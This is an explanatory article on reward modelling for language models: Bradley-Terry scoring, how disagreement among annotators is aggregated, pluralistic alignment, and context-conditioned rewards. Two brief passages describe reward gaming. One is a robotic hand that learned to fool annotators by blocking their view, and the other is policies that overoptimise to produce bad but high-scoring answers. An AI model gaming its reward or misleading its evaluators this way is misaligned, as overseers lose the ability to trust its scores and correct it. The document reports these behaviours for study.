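# Reward modelling for steerable and context-sensitive AI systems, and how it is evaluated

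## Reward models, context and steering

A reward model is a program that scores responses to prompts in place of a human judge. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, cannot have a person grade every answer a model writes during training. Instead, they collect a limited number of human comparisons between answers, train a reward model to agree with them, and use it to grade the rest. The language model that writes the answers is called the policy.

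Early reward models learned one standard of quality from the pooled judgements of many paid annotators and applied it to every user. But the better answer often depends on who is asking, for what purpose and under what instructions, so researchers now try to build reward models whose scores change with that information. A reward model's scores are only a proxy for what people value. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, prefer the term "reward model" because it describes a target for optimisation without implying that the model represents human values accurately.

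### From comparisons to scores

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. Developers first draw responses from a base model and ask annotators which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. Each comparison gives a preference pair, with one response labelled chosen and the other rejected. Developers then fit the reward model to these labels and train the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In practice they repeat these steps several times, because the changed policy writes responses unlike those the annotators first saw.

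The ideas behind reward modelling predate chatbots, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces them to economics, philosophy and optimal control. They are appealing because people can usually recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one, or write a formula for one. But the reward model learns only what annotators approved of, given what they could see. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators watched flat images of a robotic hand meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, because from that angle they could not tell whether it was really approaching the object.

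To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the model assigns a probability of 0.73 to a person preferring A. Training minimises the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice, which is called the loss. Here the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the annotator chose A, and 1.31 if the annotator chose B.

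| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's. The gradient on each score is equal in size to the probability the model gave to the wrong ranking, so the model changes a good deal when it has a pair in the wrong order and hardly at all when it ranks a pair correctly by a gap of 3.0.

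Adding ten to a reward model's score for every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities or losses, so a score of 2.0 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to that prompt. The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the difference, so a chosen response that wins by 0.01 counts as much as one that wins by 3.0.

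### Two uses of the score

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A developer samples N responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy unchanged but requires generating N responses for each one the user reads.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm, samples responses and raises the probability of those that score higher than a second network, the critic, predicted. It clips each update to keep the policy close to the version that generated the samples.

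Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RRC* that the critic makes PPO complex and often unstable. A later algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has no critic. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.0 get values of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training makes the first response more likely and the last less likely. Here too, adding a constant to every score would leave these values unchanged.

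A policy optimised too heavily against a reward model learns to produce bad responses that score well, a failure known as overoptimisation. To limit this, developers usually penalise the policy for diverging from the starting model.

### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model outputs one number for each response. Developers usually take an existing language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train the result with the Bradley-Terry loss. The model gives no reasons for its number, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts this opacity first among the design's weaknesses.

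A generative reward model keeps a language model's ability to generate text. It takes an instruction, the prompt and two responses, and generates a verdict such as "A" or "B", often after some reasoning. Its training loss is the negative log of the probability it assigns to the correct label.

Which kind of reward model is better depends on how it is used. Wang and colleagues trained one of each kind from the same small model (LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct) on the same preference data. The generative model was clearly better at ranking responses on two benchmarks, but most of its advantage disappeared when the two models supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way the generative model's verdict is converted into a number. The usual method takes the probability that the model writes "A" when A is the new response and B is a reference response. After the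 model has reasoned to a conclusion, that probability tends to be close to 0 or 1, so a slightly better response gets almost the same reward as a much better one. They instead counted how many other sampled responses each response beat. On AlpacaEval2, a test of open-ended chat, the resulting policy scored 41.3%, against 35.8% with the probability method.

Counting wins may not produce a clear ranking, because a generative model may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A scalar model cannot produce such a cycle, because it gives each response a single score and scores have an order.

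The comparison gives a different result on long answers. On *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for such answers, scalar models score higher overall, but generative models score higher on mathematical reasoning, where most scalar models reach only about 70%. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues held the training data constant, whereas the benchmark compared models with different training histories. *Long-form RewardBench* attributes the generative models' middling results partly to a lack of preference data in their training.

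### Where context comes in

Suppose someone types "INR of 6 on warfarin, what now?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and the INR measures how slowly the blood clots. A value of 6 is too high for almost any patient. Response A discusses which doses to withhold, when vitamin K is appropriate and when to repeat the test. Response B explains that the blood is clotting too slowly, tells the reader to ring the clinic the same day and lists signs of bleeding to watch for. Response A is better for a doctor, while Response B is better for a patient at home.

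A reward model that sees only the prompt and two responses, A and B, must rank them the same way whoever is asking. Suppose half of the annotators picture a doctor asking and prefer A, while the other half picture a patient and prefer B. The model then minimises its loss by scoring the responses equally, which gives a loss of 0.69 per pair, and its pairwise accuracy cannot rise above chance. If the input also states who is asking, the model can score A one point higher for the doctor and B one point higher for the patient. This reduces the loss to 0.31 per pair and ranks every pair correctly.

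*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between basic and non-basic value judgements. A judgement is basic if it is meant to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic if further facts could overturn it. Pitis and colleagues argue that many, perhaps most, of the comparisons annotators make are non-basic, which helps to explain why annotators agree with one another only about 65% of the time. If the right label depends on who asked the question and the annotator doesn't know, the annotator makes an assumption, and the reward model learns that assumption along with the preference.

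Context, then, is information beyond the prompt that can change which response is better. It comes from three sources.

*Instructions* specify how to answer. The best-known example is the system prompt, text that a chatbot's operator places before each conversation. OpenAI introduced it in 2023, and other companies followed. In the warfarin case, the instruction "Write for clinicians" would make A the better answer.

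The *situation* is what is going on around the request. If the patient is already bleeding, a response that says to get emergency care at once may be better than both of these, whoever is reading.

The *user* provides context that persists across requests, such as their profession, values, preference for short answers and past choices. A user profile is a written description of these facts. It is the hardest kind of context to apply because most of a profile is irrelevant to most questions. For example, the fact that a user is a doctor matters for the warfarin question but hardly matters for a request for a birthday poem.

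The sources can also conflict. For example, a doctor may write to a public helpline whose system prompt specifies plain language, and someone then has to decide which source should take priority.

### Steerability

A reward model is steerable to the extent that its outputs change in the intended direction, and by the intended amount, when the context changes. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure both for language models that rewrite text. It represents a text as a point in a space whose dimensions are measurable properties, such as reading difficulty and length, each scaled from 0 to 1. A request specifies a target point, and the steering error is the distance from the model's output to that target.

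For example, a user might want to raise a text's difficulty from 0.4 to 0.6 while keeping its length at 0.4. If the model returns a text at 0.5 for difficulty and 0.6 for length, the steering error is 0.22, and it has two parts. Difficulty rose by only half as much as the user wanted, which Chang and colleagues call miscalibration. Length rose by 0.2 when it should have stayed the same, and this side effect accounts for most of the movement.

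Real models do this too. Llama-3.3-70B, the best model Chang and colleagues tested, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for targets picked at random. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but side effects stayed large in all of them. Llama-3.3-70B's median side effect was 0.718, on a scale where 1 means that all movement was at right angles to the request.

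These figures describe models that generate text, but reward models can make similar errors of both kinds. A reward model told that the user is a doctor may raise a technical answer's score too little for it to beat a plain one, or so much that a technical answer with a wrong dose beats a correct plain one. It may also begin to favour longer answers on every subject, though nothing in the profile calls for that. The usual tests catch only part of this. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward model a user profile and two responses and checks whether it picks the one that fits. This shows whether the model prefers the right response in that pair, but doesn't measure how much the profile changed the scores.

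A reward model could react strongly to the word "doctor" by relying on a caricature of what doctors like. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) therefore tests for fidelity to the stated condition, which a change in the output does not establish.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Steering is one way for an AI system to respond when people reasonably want different things. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways, which Wu and Bodhwani illustrate with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

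Under *Overton pluralism*, the system presents every reasonable view: expand widely, expand with exemptions, or leave things alone. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of opinions the public finds acceptable at a given time. It is hard to decide how wide the window should be. If it is too wide, the system gives fringe claims the same prominence as well-supported ones.

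Under *steerable pluralism*, the system adopts a view that someone specifies. If it is told to prioritise access for people with limited mobility, it consistently answers the car-free question with that priority. Formally, given a query x and an attribute a, the model must produce a response that faithfully reflects a. Someone must still decide which attributes to allow, and a crude one, such as "answer as a Muslim would", encourages stereotyping.

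Under *distributional pluralism*, the system gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If half of the residents want a broad expansion, half of its answers support one. This suits a researcher piloting a survey but not a customer-service line, and it reproduces common opinions even where they are harmful. Ordinary alignment training seems to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after such training with the answers that people in several countries gave to survey questions. On their distance measure, where 0 means identical distributions, the gap between Google's Gemma 7B and respondents in Japan grew from 0.33 to 0.51.

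A good match overall can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one 80% in favour of a proposal and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' views still gets overall support right, at 50%, while misrepresenting both groups.

Reward models that follow context are mainly suited to steering, because they can score how well a single response fits a given user or instruction. Matching the range of views in a population is harder because it depends on many answers taken together. A policy trained to maximise a fixed score will drift towards the top-scoring answer, whatever share of people hold it.

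Scholars disagree about whether fitting a model to one individual counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation, including personalised reward models, as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as separate from pluralism, because accurately predicting one person's preferences is not evidence that a system represents the disagreements of a population. Their caution is sound when someone claims to represent a public, but it matters less for a tool meant only to serve its user, where the difficulties are more practical. One is how to make the score reflect the context, which can be supplied as text beside the prompt, stated as explicit criteria, or inferred from the user's earlier choices. The other is how to tell whether the model used the context correctly when the score changes.

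## What one reward model learns when people disagree

Pitis and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 65% between annotators. If every preference pair divided annotators in the same proportion, about 77% would prefer one response and 23% the other, since two annotators chosen at random would then agree with probability 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65. A reward model that gives each response a single score applies the same ranking to both groups.

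### How much people disagree, and about what

Experts agree a little more often. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 71.4% agreement among experts who compared 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, with three experts judging each pair. They agreed more on law than on the arts. A model trained on these labels could exceed 71.4% accuracy, although the paper treats that figure as a practical upper bound. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so a model that always picked the majority's choice would match about 86% of their individual labels.

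People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they picked the same response in 68.0% of them. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they picked it again in 17 of 29 cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that even a reward model built for one person has to learn from inconsistent labels.

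Developers have usually treated disagreement as noise of this kind. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption on two datasets that keep each annotator's label. Four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses in MultiPref, and three to five people judged each of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2. Annotators favoured opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where all the preferences were slight.

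Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the causes, often several for one pair. Length was the most common, at 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when one person asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Formatting and unclear requests each played a part in at least a fifth of cases. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The three researchers who sorted the causes agreed only moderately with one another. Still, they traced more than 75% of disagreements to taste or unclear requests, and more careful labelling would not remove those disagreements.

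### The Borda rule inside a reward model

An annotator's choice depends on things the reward model never receives, such as who the annotator was, what instructions they had and what they assumed about the user. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call these things hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They proved that Bradley-Terry training combines judgements from different hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another response. The response with the higher Borda count always gets the higher score, assuming unlimited data, a separate score for every response and equally frequent comparisons of every pair.

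Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Response A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, so its shares of the two comparisons add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. But B's shares add up to 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, because everyone places B above C, and C's add up to 0.4. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on these shares gives B a score 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C.

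| Comparison | Share of people who prefer the first | Probability under the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A against C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B against C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The fitted model ranks A and B in the wrong order because no set of three scores can reproduce all three shares, so training spreads the error across them.

In a survey of this literature, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the result must follow the Borda count. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in any one score brings no improvement. For each response y, this requires the predicted wins against the other responses z to add up to the observed wins:

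Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y preferred to z)

In the table, the predicted wins for A are 0.42 + 0.78 = 1.20, which equals its observed total. The left-hand side rises as r(y) rises, so a response with more total wins must have a higher score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this equation in 1929.

Even with unlimited data, training does not always find the ranking with the best pairwise accuracy. In the example, the learned ranking B, A, C agrees with 67% of the labels, while A, B, C would agree with 73%.

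The winner also depends on which responses developers happened to sample. Without C, A beats B. If A and B are equally common in the sample, B takes the lead once C makes up more than a fifth of it, although C is nobody's first choice. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example in which raising one response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% swaps the order of the other two. They also tested the effect on a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The Borda rule ranked first an answer that was only the second or third choice of each political group, and a modest change in the sampling put a different answer first.

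Language models make this problem worse because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Each paraphrase counts as a separate opponent, so a common answer affects the totals more than a rare one. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a remedy that gives less weight to responses that are close to many others, which requires defining which responses count as close.

Annotators can also exploit the rule. If the 60% group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would drop to 0.8 and A would win with 1.2. Paid annotators who label scattered pairs have little reason to do this, but customers whose ratings shape a product they depend on might have more.

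The theorem doesn't describe real reward models exactly, because all their scores come from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank a pair wrongly even when every annotator agrees on it. The same weights have to fit all comparisons, so the model may rank a unanimous pair wrongly if most comparisons, or those with the largest effect on the loss, move the weights in the opposite direction from that pair.

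Policy training then widens any gap between the scores. In the idealised case, it multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of optimisation. When β is 10, the gap of 0.31 multiplies B's probability relative to A's by about 21. B can therefore almost replace A, even though it loses to A by 60 to 40 in a direct comparison.

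### What majorities and averages would choose

A majority rule would choose A. It depends only on which response most people prefer in each pair, and ordinary comparisons can show that if enough people judge each pair. But majority preferences can form a cycle. If three equal groups rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no response beats both of the others.

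Many developers collect several labels for each pair and train on only the majority label, without treating this as a choice of voting rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests and B wins one, so using majority labels moves A to the top.

An average of utilities also takes account of how much each person cares. Suppose the 60% group values A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the 40% group values B at 3, C at 2 and A at 1. The averages are 6.4 for A and 1.8 for B. Now suppose the larger group values A at 3, B at 2 and C at 0, while the smaller group values B at 10, C at 9 and A at 0. The averages become 1.8 for A and 5.2 for B, but each group's rankings and comparisons are the same as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally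 that even unlimited comparisons cannot always identify the response with the highest average utility.

To compute that average, a developer needs to know how strong each person's preferences are, on a scale that means the same thing for everyone. Numerical ratings would provide this if everyone used the rating scale in the same way. Knowing which labels come from the same person also helps. Shirali and colleagues show that even a second comparison from each annotator allows some correction. Halpern and colleagues report that, under further assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences in the population. How long someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

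Whether average utility is a better target than the Borda count depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US aid programme for low-income students. For a minority, college is affordable only if they know about the grants. The Borda count favours leaving the information out because a mild preference counts as much as an urgent need, while average utility favours including it. But Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that average utility, because it weights preferences by intensity, could also let a small group with extreme views decide the outcome.

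The Borda count can also be defended. In the example with three responses, nobody ranks B last, whereas 40% of people rank A last, so a company that wants one answer acceptable to everyone might reasonably choose B. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. The usual objection is that bland answers then beat distinctive ones.

The choice of rule matters less when disagreement is noise. If hidden context adds independent errors with the same distribution to the value of every response, the Borda count and average utility generally produce the same ranking. Slips of attention may behave roughly like this, but a preference for short answers does not, because it lowers the value of all long answers together. Length is the most common source of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found.

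Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, also measure how much average utility a rule can lose. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average the rule achieves, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. It depends on η, which describes how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. When η is large, the distortion of the Borda winner can reach at least about η, while no rule that receives one comparison per person can guarantee less than about η/2. Nash learning from human feedback achieves about η/2. It trains a policy, without using scores, to do as well as possible in pairwise comparisons against its strongest rival. When majorities form a cycle, the policy varies its answer among the responses in the cycle. These distortion figures are worst-case bounds, so they do not show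 how much utility an ordinary chatbot loses.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

One repair is to have the reward model output a range of scores for each response, so that divided opinion shows up as a wide range. Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions. The categorical version assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels. The other version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and gives the probability of a preference as:

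P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1.0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the probability is 0.92. If both standard deviations are 2.0, it falls to 0.64. More data would not shrink the spread to zero, because it represents differences between contexts rather than uncertainty from a small sample.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other half the more harmless one. When a model trains on both halves together without labels to distinguish them, the annotators' objective becomes hidden context. They measured the share of the variation in scores that the responses explained. With the mean-and-variance model, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data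 but only 0.53 on the combination, so the method detected the mixture without labels.

They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so for 25.1% of prompts. The categorical model did so for 13.4% when they judged each response pessimistically, by the bottom 1% of its score distribution. Accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. The pessimistic scoring accounted for the improvement, since the same model had a rate of 32.1% without it. Pessimism makes sense when one side of the disagreement concerns harm, but if people differ only in taste, it would penalise any answer that some of them dislike.

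Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can identify divided pairs among ordinary requests. Their detection score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between the scores of a pair's two responses as the sign of division.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
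|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-level classifier | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing, even when trained on every annotator's label. They gave similar score gaps to divided and agreed pairs. Generative judges also treated the two kinds of pairs similarly. One language model with a standard judging prompt picked a winner in 73.8% of divided MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones.

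The "earlier loss" in the table comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues and uses only the direction of each preference. Zhang and colleagues also used its strength. They divided the possible score differences into bands for a tie, a slight preference and a strong preference, then trained the model to match how often annotators gave each label. This restored the lost accuracy and improved detection, but a detector with a score of 0.648 would still miss many divided pairs or flag many on which annotators agreed.

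A distribution also leaves out who prefers what. A developer could use it to drop pairs people disagree on from training, or to collect more labels for them. But a policy cannot use it to choose an answer for a particular user, so Pitis and colleagues prefer to make the context explicit.

### Keeping several reward functions

Another fix is to keep several reward functions, each with its own consistent ranking. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose that the functions should split on each pair of responses in the same proportions as people do, which they call pairwise calibration. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, reward functions with 70% of the total weight should score it higher.

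Formally, let r₁ to r_k be the reward functions and α₁ to α_k their weights, which sum to 1. The share of weight that favours response y over response z is:

p̂(y, z) = Σ α_j · 1[r_j(y) > r_j(z)]

The term in square brackets is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The objective is to minimise the average of (p̂ − p*)² over prompts and pairs of responses, where p*(y, z) is the true share of people who prefer y to z. In the earlier example, a function that ranks A, B, C with weight 0.6 and one that ranks B, C, A with weight 0.4 together reduce this error to zero. Any single function has some error. The average squared error is 0.173 for the Borda ranking B, A, C and 0.107 for the majority ranking A, B, C.

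The method needs several labels per pair but no record of who gave them, so the functions need not correspond to real groups of people. If opinion divides evenly on every pair, half of the population might rank the options A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, or half might rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. The pairwise shares are identical in both cases, so no method could use them to distinguish the two populations.

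A small set of reward functions is enough in principle. The proof draws k people at random and uses their preferences as the reward functions. The expected squared error is then at most 1/(4k), so 5 functions can achieve an error of 0.05 and 25 can achieve 0.01. However, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set unless P equals NP, which would mean that a large class of apparently hard problems has fast solutions.

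They therefore build the set step by step. The first reward model trains on the share of annotators who chose each response, instead of the standard majority label. Each later model trains on the remaining error, and they adjust all the weights after adding it. They tested sets of up to eight models, all built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on four datasets. The average share of annotators in the majority ranged from 63% in MultiPref to 84% in a collection of Reddit summaries. One dataset, PersonalLLM, used scores from other models in place of human annotators.

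On all four datasets, two to four reward functions had a lower calibration error on new prompts than any single all-or-nothing reward function could achieve. The best such function always predicts the majority's choice, which still gives a squared error of 0.137 on a pair of responses on which people split 63 to 37. Improvements tapered off at around six functions. The functions also ranked responses differently, but they differed least on the Reddit data.

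This benchmark is fairly easy to beat. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model outputs probabilities, so it can also express a split of 63 to 37, and the comparison does not show that several functions would beat a single model trained to predict the vote shares. The advantage of having several functions is that a developer can train a separate policy on each. A product can then show users several answers, sample a policy according to the weights, or, given information about a particular user, pick the policy that suits them.

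Matching people's preferences on pairs of responses also does not ensure a match on longer lists. The share of reward functions that rank a response first among ten may differ from the share of people who would, and pairwise labels are not enough to tell whether it does. For highly contested questions, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* suggests that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than one that reproduces public opinion.

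### Values that come from the base model

A reward model's leanings come both from its labels and from the language model it is built on, which has already learned from vast amounts of text before it sees any preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined what carries over from that earlier training. The study took ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, and had each score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Scoring the whole vocabulary shows which one-token answers each model rates highest and lowest, without relying on a sample.

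The researchers used 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. They interpreted the scores with word lists that psychologists had sorted into two broad dimensions. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "freedom", while communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing, so the models probably don't simply favour certain words whatever the question. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

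The difference also appeared among the highest-scoring tokens, which matter most when a policy learns to maximise the score. In the top ten, Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The two families also differed on a second word list, which covers moral concerns such as care, fairness and authority. This evidence is weaker, because for authority, loyalty and sanctity the difference ran in the same direction whether the question was about the best thing or the worst.

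To find the source, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assigned to agency and communion words. They found the same difference, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions trained only to predict text. In all 21 pairings of larger models from the two families, "Freedom" was more characteristic of Llama and "Love" of Gemma, and the contrast generally grew with model size.

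To test whether preference training could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the two small base models with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. They also trained models on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset. More data reduced the difference, and removing most of it took about 100,000 pairs.

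That figure may not hold for other models or values. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even further towards communion than Gemma-based ones, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close their gap with either Gemma-based or Llama-based models. Another team trained Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on more than 630,000 pairs, and a large difference between them remained. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its leanings too.

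One-word answers are unlike normal chatbot use, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in slightly longer replies. The controlled experiments do show that two developers can train on the same human judgements and get reward models with different values. Reward models also favour secular values and long answers by default, and a user's stated preferences have to outweigh all of these defaults before the score matches what the user wants.

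## Conditioning the reward on a written context

The simplest way to make a score depend on the user or the situation is to describe them in the reward model's input. A developer adds a short text to the prompt, such as "The user is a hospital doctor", and the reward model outputs r(x, z, y), its score for response y to prompt x in context z. The architecture and the Bradley-Terry loss can stay the same. The text doesn't specify which response is better, so the model has to infer that from the context.

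Pitis and colleagues studied this approach in 2024. Chatbots already relied on system prompts, but the researchers found no public dataset in which preferences depended strongly on context. They divided the task into two steps. A person or a model first identifies the context, and a reward model then judges the responses in that context.

### Two sources of error

Suppose the warfarin question arrives with no sign of who sent it, and there is a 0.3 chance that the sender is a doctor and a 0.7 chance that the sender is a patient. The technical response A is 2 points better than the plain response B for a doctor, but 1 point worse for a patient. On average A is slightly worse, because 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1. Suppose a reward model estimates both chances as 0.5, and the difference between A and B as +1.5 for a doctor and −1 for a patient. Its average is +0.25, which is 0.35 too high, so it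 wrongly scores A above B.

Pitis and colleagues derived an upper bound on this error. Let p(z) be the probability of context z, let Δ(z) be the score difference between the two responses in that context, and let p̂ and Δ̂ be the model's estimates. The error is the gap between the true average, Σ p(z)Δ(z), and the estimated one, Σ p̂(z)Δ̂(z). Subtracting and adding Σ p(z)Δ̂(z) splits the gap into two parts:

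Σ p(z)[Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)] + Σ Δ̂(z)[p(z) − p̂(z)]

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so:

error ≤ Σ p(z)·|Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)|·|p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first sum measures the model's error in scoring responses within a given context, and the second measures its error in predicting which context applies. In the example, the sums are 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 1.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.50, so the bound is 0.65. The actual error is smaller because the two errors partly cancel. The model underestimates how much a doctor gains from response A but overestimates the chance that a doctor is asking.

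In this case, finding out who is asking helps more than judging medical answers better. Correcting only the probabilities would change the model's average to −0.25 and put the responses in the right order. Correcting only the score differences would change the average to +0.5 and increase the error to 0.6.

The bound assumes that the correct score is a probability-weighted average over contexts. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't estimate this average, because it follows the Borda count.

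How the error divides between the two sums depends on how specific the context is. With no context, there is nothing to infer, and all the error comes from judging the responses. At the other extreme, the context could be "The preferred response is A". Judging would then be trivial, but finding the right context would be as hard as answering the question. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off between these extremes is smooth. They also hypothesize that a prompt has fewer plausible contexts than possible answers, and suggest that annotators might therefore be more useful writing contexts than ranking more responses.

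### Pairs whose answer reverses

A test of whether models use context only works if they need the context to choose the correct response. An earlier dataset, Preference Bench, supplies a criterion with each pair of responses, but models chose correctly 80% to 95% of the time without seeing it. Adding the criterion raised their accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset called Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), with more than 20,000 examples. Each pair of responses appears with two contexts, one favouring each response, so a model that ignores the context can do no better than chance.

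One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response discusses nutrition and the history of the topping, and the other discusses sales and supply chains. The context is either a *criterion*, which states what matters, such as the use of verified nutritional and historical facts, or a *scenario*, which describes a situation that implies the criterion without stating it. In one scenario a student is writing for a nutrition class, and in the other a student is preparing for a business competition.

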